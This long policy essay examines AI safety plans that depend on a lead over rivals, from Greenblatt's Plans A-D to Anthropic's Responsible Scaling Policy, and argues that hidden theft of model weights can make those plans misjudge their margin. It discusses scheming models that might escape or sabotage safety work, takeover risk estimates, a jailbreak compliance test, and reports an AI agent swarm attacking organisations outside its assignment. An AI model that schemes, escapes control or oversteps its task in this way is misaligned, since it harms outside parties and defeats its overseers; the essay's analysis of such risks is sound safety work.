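# AI safety plans that depend on a lead, and what hidden theft of model weights does to them

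## Leads, model weights and theft that nobody notices

Several plans for making advanced AI safe depend on a lead. The developer or country with the most capable AI model (the leader) uses its advantage over its closest competitor (the rival) to make time for safety research, slower development or a pause when a model becomes dangerous. Some companies have written versions of this idea into their policies. Writers on national strategy have proposed it for the United States, usually with China as the rival. Every version assumes that the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is. Espionage could make that assumption false without the leader finding out, because a leading developer's most valuable asset, its model weights, is a computer file that can be copied while the original stays in place.

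### Model weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large calculation. Software turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into a guess at the next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called the model's weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until the output is good, which takes thousands of chips and often months. The weights then stay fixed, and they contain most of what the developer paid for in training. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness (2024), an influential argument for treating AI as a matter of national security, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server".

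The weights of a large model can fit on an ordinary hard drive. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights, according to a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is about 470 gigabytes. The leading American models are probably several times larger.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show what someone who has a model's weights can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests such models for their skill at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that anyone can run and modify them, strip out their safeguards, and operate copies on private systems where nobody can monitor the use. One long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million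 tokens (word fragments), cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Someone who stole a closed model could do much the same, but would also need the program that runs the weights, which a competent rival could probably rebuild. A few racks of suitable chips are enough to use the model, but putting thousands of copies to work on research takes data centres.

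Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, and the model goes on answering customers. Reading the file is also routine, since every server that runs the model has to load it. The owner therefore learns of a theft only by catching the intruder, noticing the outgoing data, hearing of it from an informant or an intelligence service, or recognising its own model in a competitor's product. If a rival gets in quietly and uses the copy only internally, there is no such product to recognise. The difficulty of getting in depends on the owner's defences, which the research organisation RAND grades from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, enough against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Here, a hidden theft means a rival copying the weights without the victim's knowledge.

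### What a lead consists of

A lead is the time the rival would need to match the leader's present capability if the leader stopped improving. The leader has to estimate this time from the rival's products, publications and purchases, and from any intelligence it has. That estimate is the believed lead. The true lead is the time that remains after accounting for secret thefts.

Suppose the leader sees its rival's products trailing by eight months and plans for an eight-month lead. If the rival copied the leader's best model a month ago and has the chips to run it, the rival now starts from where the leader was a month ago. The leader still believes it is eight months ahead, but its actual lead is the time the rival needs to make one month of the leader's progress with its own people, methods and chips, which could be more or less than a month.

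The rival's own resources matter in this example because a lead has several sources. One is the model itself, which the developer can use immediately for software or AI research. Another is the developer's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods it used to train the model. The developer may also have more computing power, and its staff know from experience which ideas fail. A thief who copies only the weights gets the model and can learn something about its design, but little about the data and procedures that produced it. The thief doesn't gain the developer's computing power or its staff's experience.

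These parts are very unequal between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies intended to spend in 2026 alone. Talent is much closer to even. As many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese.

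Algorithmic secrets are harder to value. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, and that the secrets accumulating inside American companies could give a rival the equivalent of 10 to 100 times more computing power. He expected those companies to pull years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. Two years later, the measured gaps were months long. The secrets may have leaked, or Chinese developers may have found good methods of their own. Chan credits those developers with genuine innovations in published work.

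The value of stolen weights also depends on what the model can do. Situational Awareness concedes that GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much without the recipe behind them. It warns about the theft of a model that can do AI research unaided. Such a copy would do the work of much of the staff a rival lacks and could work out the missing methods, so a rival that was far behind could start automating its own research immediately. On this argument, as models improve, stealing the weights also gives a rival more of the other parts of a lead, and computing power remains a separate advantage the longest.

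Theft of weights is different from distillation, though news reports often confuse the two. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. The developer needs only a customer's access, and the teacher's weights never leave their owner's servers. The gains can be large. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But the student gets only some of the teacher's skills. According to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced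 chips. It also leaves accounts and messages in the victim's own systems, which the victim can search. This is partly why three US agencies could describe the practice publicly in September 2026, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Published measurements of the gap already include whatever a rival gains by distillation, because those gains show up in its released models, but they don't include a stolen model that stays in a private data centre.

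### The measured gaps

Several organisations have measured a rival's lag, which is how long ago the leader's released models were about as good as the rival's best released model is now. Nobody has measured a lead directly, because no leader has stopped improving its models.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the top model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months. This test favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamplings. When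 Epoch required an outright higher score, the lag was six months.

Four months is better read as the low end of the range. In the same data, the average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on the public ones that make up its index.

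An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also from May 2026, supports the same conclusion. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber skills, software engineering and mathematics. It used a technique from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results places every model on a single scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared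 to match American models that were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimated gap by six months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not have trained on.

AISI's July 2026 figure covers only cyber tasks. Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. They also had models attack simulated company networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. These two results give the published range of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests,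 and thinks its set-up slightly underrated the open models. In October the gap in cyber skills looked no smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Chan gave Congress a looser figure, that China's best models lag American ones "by several months or more". Later estimates are mostly similar. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and the Hindustan Times article gives three to six. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a projection in November 2026 that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. For general capability in 2026, the evidence seems to best support a lag of six to eight months.

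That range describes the gap between China and the United States. The gaps between American companies are far smaller. In Epoch's data from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156, with wide, overlapping margins of error. If a company's plan depends on its lead over the next American company, that lead may be too small to measure from public tests.

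A measured lag can also differ from the lead that a plan would use. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they draw from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They think it is more useful to ask how large the gap would become if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. If that is right, a rival that depends on following would need longer to catch a leader that had stopped advancing than today's lag suggests.

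All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. CAISI's chart covers the "most capable publicly released" models of each country, and Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best work. Companies on both sides limit what they release. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release, that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of a model before releasing it. A leader knows what it has not released and can correct for it, but it does not know what its rival has not released. A rival that ran a stolen copy in private and went on releasing its own weaker models would show the same six-to-eight-month lag as one that had stolen nothing.

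### What a lead is for

The plans put a lead to three uses, and a hidden theft interferes with each at a different point.

A leader can use its lead for safety work by moving researchers and computing power from making models more capable to alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend even when nobody is watching. This is often called burning the lead. The length of the lead limits how much of this work the leader can do before rivals catch up. Situational Awareness calls one to two years a reasonable margin for getting safety right and one to two months no margin at all. If a leader believes it is eight months ahead and sets aside six of them for safety work, but its true lead is one month, it could fall behind early in the programme with most of the work still to do. It would keep to the original schedule because it would have no reason to change it.

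A leader can also slow down without stopping, for instance by limiting the computing power used for training or by testing finished models for longer before release. ChinaTalk argues that this shrinks the lead less than people tend to assume, because a rival that learns from American models has less to learn from when those models are released later. But a rival that has stolen the unreleased model doesn't need to wait for the release, and if it still has access to the leader's network, it can steal the next one as well. If the leader judged the rival's progress by its public releases, the rival would appear to have slowed down too.

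A pause at a dangerous threshold means stopping development when a model reaches a capability, such as automating AI research, that the developer considers too risky to go beyond without better safeguards. Developers usually learn that a model has reached such a threshold by testing it, and by then the weights are already on the company's servers. If a rival copied them before the pause began, it also has the dangerous capability and can keep building on it while the leader waits.

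## The case for spending a lead on safety work

The argument for spending a lead on safety work is that a lead gives a careful company time to work on alignment without needing anyone else's agreement. That time is most useful when the leader's models have become dangerous and the rival does not yet have anything like them. On this view, a company that reaches that point eight months before its rival and uses the eight months to pull further ahead has wasted its best chance of avoiding a disaster.

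People who accept this reasoning still disagree about how much risk each month removes, and therefore about how long a lead has to be.

### Plans A to D

The time available for safety work depends on how much governments and companies will give up for it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, calls this willingness political will, and in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) he orders the possible scenarios by how much of it there is. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their aims.

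| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little computing power | None that the company sets aside |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Plan A doesn't depend on a lead, because the main competitors slow down together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends one version, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

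Plans B and C both spend a lead on safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for it. Under Plan C, a company has only the months it is ahead when its models become dangerous. It aims to quickly hand over most of its research and strategic decisions to AI systems, including the work of building their successors. Greenblatt accepts that this handoff could be "janky".

He gave rough estimates of the chance that AI systems take control from humans: 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Elsewhere he guessed around 20% for a careful company with a three-month lead (Anthropic, in his example), and expected two or three years spent well on safety to lower the risk substantially further. These are one researcher's judgments, and nobody can check them against past cases. They also don't isolate the effect of extra time, because a company willing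 to stop for three months would presumably give its safety researchers far more staff and computing power than Plan D's small team gets, which would account for some of the improvement. If the numbers are roughly right, though, a company willing to spend even a short lead on safety would remove a large share of the risk, and most of the remaining risk would take years to remove.

### A company plan in four phases

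The fullest version of Plan C is the alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040* that Greenblatt and a co-author call a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads and that its leadership will make large sacrifices, such as a delay of several months, to lower the risk of a takeover. But the leadership also leans towards going ahead and would run a large risk to improve its chances of winning. In their scenario, without a change of course, an American or foreign competitor overtakes the company within 1 to 12 months. Much of the plan would also suit a government wanting to regulate its own companies as tightly as it could without losing to China.

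The first phase, preparation, has begun. It ends when AI systems triple the pace of AI research work, or can do nearly all of an experienced research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. Until then, the models are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity's survival or to transform safety research.

In the second phase, the models become useful and dangerous at the same time. A model may now be scheming, which means behaving well to hide its own aims. The company keeps making its models more capable, limits the damage a scheming model could do, and works out how to get good safety research from models it cannot fully trust.

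In the third phase, the pause, the company stops raising its models' general capability and uses most of its lead to make the current ones trustworthy. The fourth phase begins with the handoff. The AI systems then make the strategic decisions, so the humans in charge no longer need an overall strategy.

By default, the pause starts when a model reaches a threshold that Greenblatt and his co-author call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". A Min-H model's general abilities would be enough for a handoff if the model were also aligned. It must at least be able to automate AI research and the continuing safety work. It doesn't have to be aligned yet, because the pause is meant for aligning it, and the company can still use that time to improve particular skills that the safety work needs. Nobody knows how powerful such a model would be in other respects. One of the two writers guessed, with 80% confidence,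 that it would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times.

### Why the pause comes late

Stopping earlier, while the models are weaker, looks safer. The argument for waiting is that a month of pause produces more safety research when better models do the work, and that researchers learn more from studying a system similar to the one they worry about.

In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI speeds up AI research by a factor *A*, it speeds up safety research by the smaller factor *A*^0.6. A pause of *L* months then gives *L* × *A*^0.6 months of safety research at the ordinary human pace. At the end of the preparation phase, when *A* is 3, a six-month pause gives about 12 months' worth. When *A* is 15, the level at which Greenblatt expects AI to write code better than any human, the same pause gives about 30. The formula probably overstates the gain at later stages, because Greenblatt expects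 safety research to fall further behind beyond *A* = 15, as people struggle to get good safety work from the models while also keeping them under restraint.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same argument about the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when people called for a pause in 2023, he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks slowing down is worthwhile now because researchers can learn so much from today's models.

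Waiting is risky because the company has to run possibly scheming models all the way up to Min-H, and one of them could escape or sabotage the safety work before the pause begins. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some of this risk in exchange for more time later. The trade makes sense only if the danger before Min-H is small compared with the danger after it, which depends on how well the company can restrain its models until then. They would have the company pause earlier if its methods of restraint stopped working before Min-H, or if its lead were large enough for both an early pause and the one at Min-H. They would also have it pause earlier if its security were poor, and in that case they think it might simply move at its rival's pace.

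The planners see less reason to go past Min-H before handing off, because they expect human understanding, rather than the models' abilities, to limit the research. People would have to check a more capable model's work before relying on it, so most of the extra speed would be wasted.

A late pause also makes a theft more serious. A Min-H model can, by definition, automate AI research, so it is the kind of model whose theft Aschenbrenner warned about in Situational Awareness. The roadmap's short passage on security ranks protecting the weights above all other security work, but the default timetable takes the 1 to 12 months as given.

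### How much of the lead to keep

The company has to weigh how long to pause, because each extra month makes a safe handoff more likely but also gives competitors more time to overtake it. It has reason to pause longer if there are signs that the models are scheming or that the research is harder than expected, and to stop sooner if there are signs that a competitor is close. It therefore needs good information about its rivals throughout the pause, and if a theft of its model weights stays hidden, it lacks the most important sign that a competitor is close.

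The company should not spend its whole lead, because the AI systems that take over the work will need time too. They have to build successors at least as well aligned as themselves, and testing each generation slows them down. A competitor that skips the tests can move faster. If the safe methods need little extra time or computing power, the leader can share them, competitors will probably adopt them, and the remaining lead will matter less. If the methods need a lot more of either, competitors in a hurry won't use them. The leader's systems would then have to stay ahead of everyone else despite the extra burden, win regulation that binds the others, or stop the others by sabotage. All of these take time, and sabotage would be an attack on another company or country.

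Greenblatt and his co-author also consider a company that stops making its models more capable, puts all its resources into safety and lets a competitor overtake it, hoping that whoever builds the decisive system will use its safety research. They think this may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but they doubt that any chief executive would allow it and worry that the competitor would make poor use of the research.

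Even if a company followed their plan, they write, a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome, because a few months is not enough to be confident about the models. They expect real companies to do worse. Companies will pass the thresholds too fast and never decide on a handoff, which will happen by default once people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. The case for spending the lead is that the company will face the same dangerous models either way, and it is better to face them after some months of concentrated work.

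Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes an earlier, broadly similar plan. In it, a careful hypothetical developer called Magma advances quickly until its models meaningfully speed up AI research. Until then, Magma spends most of its safety effort on preparation, which includes getting ready to use AI for safety research and building extreme security. This order has an advantage against theft, because security takes a long time to build and Magma starts on it before it has the model most worth stealing.

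### A lead for the whole country

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a national version of the argument by contrasting two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips, closed off large-scale distillation, and built a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. When American companies release a much more capable model in 2028, China has no equivalent until 2029 or 2030, and democracies have "breathing room" to set the rules for the technology. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and China is only a few months behind.

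Anthropic argues in the paper that when a rival is close behind, companies feel pushed to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also doubts that the rival would be careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

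Anthropic's proposal requires less from a leader than Greenblatt's Plan B, which uses one to three years of lead for safety work. Anthropic wants the lead to keep growing, and its paper sets no threshold for a pause and no share of the lead to use up. The lead itself is supposed to help, because companies can take more care when no rival is close behind. But it would relieve only some of the pressure. The United States is already about six to eight months ahead, and its leading companies are still racing one another, with much smaller gaps between them. Another twelve months of lead over China would not change the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

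The size of the projected lead is also uncertain. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible", and tighter controls would hold back some of its competitors. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States, which supports the lower end of the range. But ChinaTalk counts many ways of following, including published research, ideas that spread at parties in San Francisco, and spies who steal secrets or weights. Anthropic's proposals deal mainly with chips and distillation, so they would probably add less to the lead than ChinaTalk's estimate implies.

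The paper never discusses the copying of model weights, the kind of theft that matters most to its argument. It mentions Chinese hacking of major corporations and calls distillation "industrial espionage", but it explains how China stays close by only two workarounds, access to American chips and access to American models through their public interfaces. In the paper's favourable scenario, China gets a model of equal ability a year or two after the United States, but with stolen weights it could have the American model in the same year. The United States would still have far more computing power (about 11 times as much under tighter controls, by an estimate that Anthropic cites), but the promised delay before China has "similar AI capabilities" would be gone.

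### Amodei's extra year or two

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to keep a lead and also use some of it to slow down for alignment work. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) had attacked outside organisations that had nothing to do with their assignment. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same aims could take over much of the internet. He wrote that if slowing down gave companies "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

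Amodei does not expect his company's lead to supply that time. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that others could verify its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified. A company that slowed down under such an arrangement would not fall behind, because its competitors would be slowing down too.

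The second step would still use up some of the national lead if China did not join. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and he wants chip controls, measures against distillation, and stronger protection against model theft. He goes further than Anthropic's May paper by treating theft as one way a country could lose the time it meant to spend on safety work.

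ChinaTalk also expects limits on computing power to shrink the lead less than it seems, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power used. A country with 16 times its rival's computing power is four doublings ahead, and would still be three doublings ahead if it gave up half. This calculation applies only to the part of the lead that comes from chips.

### The pauses of 2026

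Companies did pause in 2026, but for reasons that had little to do with a lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July attack, which reached the AI platform Hugging Face, had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Altman's reason for the pause was a security failure, but he added that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

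In November, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run (the first large stage of training a model) by six weeks and committed to trying a 14-day waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions as a demonstration of principles he wants written into law. He mentions Anthropic's commercial lead as something the company has sacrificed, giving up "substantial chunks" of it at many points.

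These delays were short, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate their effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The projections are highly uncertain,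 but they suggest that the amount of lead a company gives up can differ from the length of its pause, and that it gives up very little if it stops one training run but continues its research.

### Whether such a lead exists

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would fall back on Plan B, developing AI as slowly as the lead allowed, only if that failed. Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI can do decades of alignment research in months, which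 no one has yet shown. Greenblatt's estimate is closer to Lifland's view, since he still sees a risk of around 20% after a three-month lead.

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, raises another objection in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He describes a company that pays lip service to the danger while ten of its employees take it seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the computing power, and anything they introduce has to require few resources and cause almost no trouble for anyone else. Some readers thought even this was too hopeful. One put the team's share at 0.3% and doubted that many useful safety measures would leave other people's work undisturbed.

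Shlegeris thinks we could end up there in two ways. The leader may be careless, or several companies may be level, with at least some of them careless. The situation in 2026 looks a good deal like the second. The gaps between the leading American companies in Epoch AI's May figures amount to two or three months at most, at OpenAI's recent pace of about a point a month. That puts the lead at the bottom of Plan C's range even before any weights are stolen.

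The planners concede most of this. Greenblatt helped develop the ideas in Shlegeris's essay, and his scheme includes the small team as Plan D. He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. He and his co-author offer the roadmap as advice and expect companies to behave less reasonably. They also hope to turn a short lead into a longer one. During the second and third phases, the company would use its AI systems to demonstrate the dangers to governments and develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that a few months of Plan C might lead to Plan B or Plan A. This is a good answer to where researchers should put their effort, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the leading company will be responsible and have months to spare.

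Under Plan D, a stolen copy does not upset the ten employees' timetable, because they never had a lead to spend, but it does create a second place where the model runs without them. Under Plan C, theft can upset the timetable. Plan C also has an information problem that exists even without espionage. A reader of Shlegeris remarked that it is hard for one company to tell that another is far ahead, and suggested that companies find ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, and tie enforceable promises to the result.

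## The case for promising to delay only while ahead

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, has included an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". In it, Anthropic promises to hold back its most dangerous models until it can make a strong case that they are safe, but only while it believes it is well ahead. Under older versions of the policy, Anthropic mainly had to know about its own models and safeguards. To apply the new promise correctly, it also has to know what its competitors have, and it would not know about a hidden theft.

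### Why tie caution to competitors

Anthropic's reason for promising to delay only while ahead is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a situation in which one developer pauses development to build safety measures while others train and release models without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had carried on. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

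Suppose only one company has a model that could cause a catastrophe. If it holds the model back, it removes the whole danger for as long as the delay lasts. Now suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. If one company holds its model back, the other four models are still in use, so the delay removes about a fifth of the danger, or less if that company was the most careful. The company still loses customers and falls behind. A delay therefore does the most good when the company is alone in the lead, and the appendix requires one mainly in that case.

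But all five companies can reason this way, and if they do, none of them stops. Each probably also thinks it is the most careful. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. The appendix is meant for the time before such bodies exist.

It is also unclear how much influence a company loses by falling behind. Anthropic hopes to influence the industry through what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a Race to the Top, in which competitors copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. In his November essay, he writes that this works best for the leading company but to some extent for others too. If he is right, a company that stopped alone would keep some of its influence, which weakens the case against stopping alone.

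### From the 2023 promise to version 3.4

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, used "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, including better protection against the theft of its weights. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise survived several revisions. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

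That policy already included a limited exception based on competitors' actions. A footnote added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In all other cases, the duty to stop still applied.

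In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for changing course. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic's example is SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, which RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

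Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment partly because it could not be sure of keeping its weights from the most capable states. But its new promise, to delay only while ahead, works as intended only if no such state, and no company supplied by one, has obtained those weights.

Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations on its own. Appendix A describes when it will be bound by them or by something close to them.

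Anthropic revised the policy four times over the next five months. The latest of these revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) still linked to it as the company's policy on 12 November, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The three scenarios in Appendix A have kept the same wording throughout, but Anthropic has changed the definition of the models they cover and stated more clearly that it may pause in other situations.

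### Which models the promise covers

Two of the three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling AI progress itself or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant AI progress itself.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, if automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration is likely. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest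 rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

Doubling the rate of AI progress is a demanding standard because each year's gain multiplies the last. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times better, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company would have to achieve in a single year to double the rate.

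By November 2026, Anthropic had concluded that it met this standard. In a prospectus amendment dated 10 November, quoted by Zinner, the company told investors that it had reached the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it did not think the model had reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But Appendix A applies when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or "will imminently" do so, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the first half of the first scenario has been met.

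Anthropic has had trouble judging its own position. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that she read her colleagues' wider investigation as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

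Anthropic has also admitted to investors that it noticed a significant past acceleration only after it had happened. All of this concerns a company studying its own records. To apply Appendix A, Anthropic has to make the same judgment about competitors, whose unreleased models and internal data it cannot see.

### "Anthropic in the lead"

The first scenario requires Anthropic to have a highly capable model, or be about to develop one, and to have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

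Because the condition calls for "clear evidence", the appendix does not require Anthropic to wait if it is unsure whether a competitor is close. "No other competitor" means that a single close rival is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. The appendix does not define "soon", so two people could agree that a rival is eight months behind and disagree about whether the promise applies.

In 2026 the small gaps between the leading American companies would make these words hard to satisfy even without theft, but larger gaps do open up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical personal blog Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead". Anthropic therefore thinks it has been close to the position described in the scenario.

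When both conditions hold, Anthropic must have a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to reach that standard, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic therefore needs clear evidence to start the delay but can end it on a change of belief alone. The appendix does not define a "significant" lead in months.

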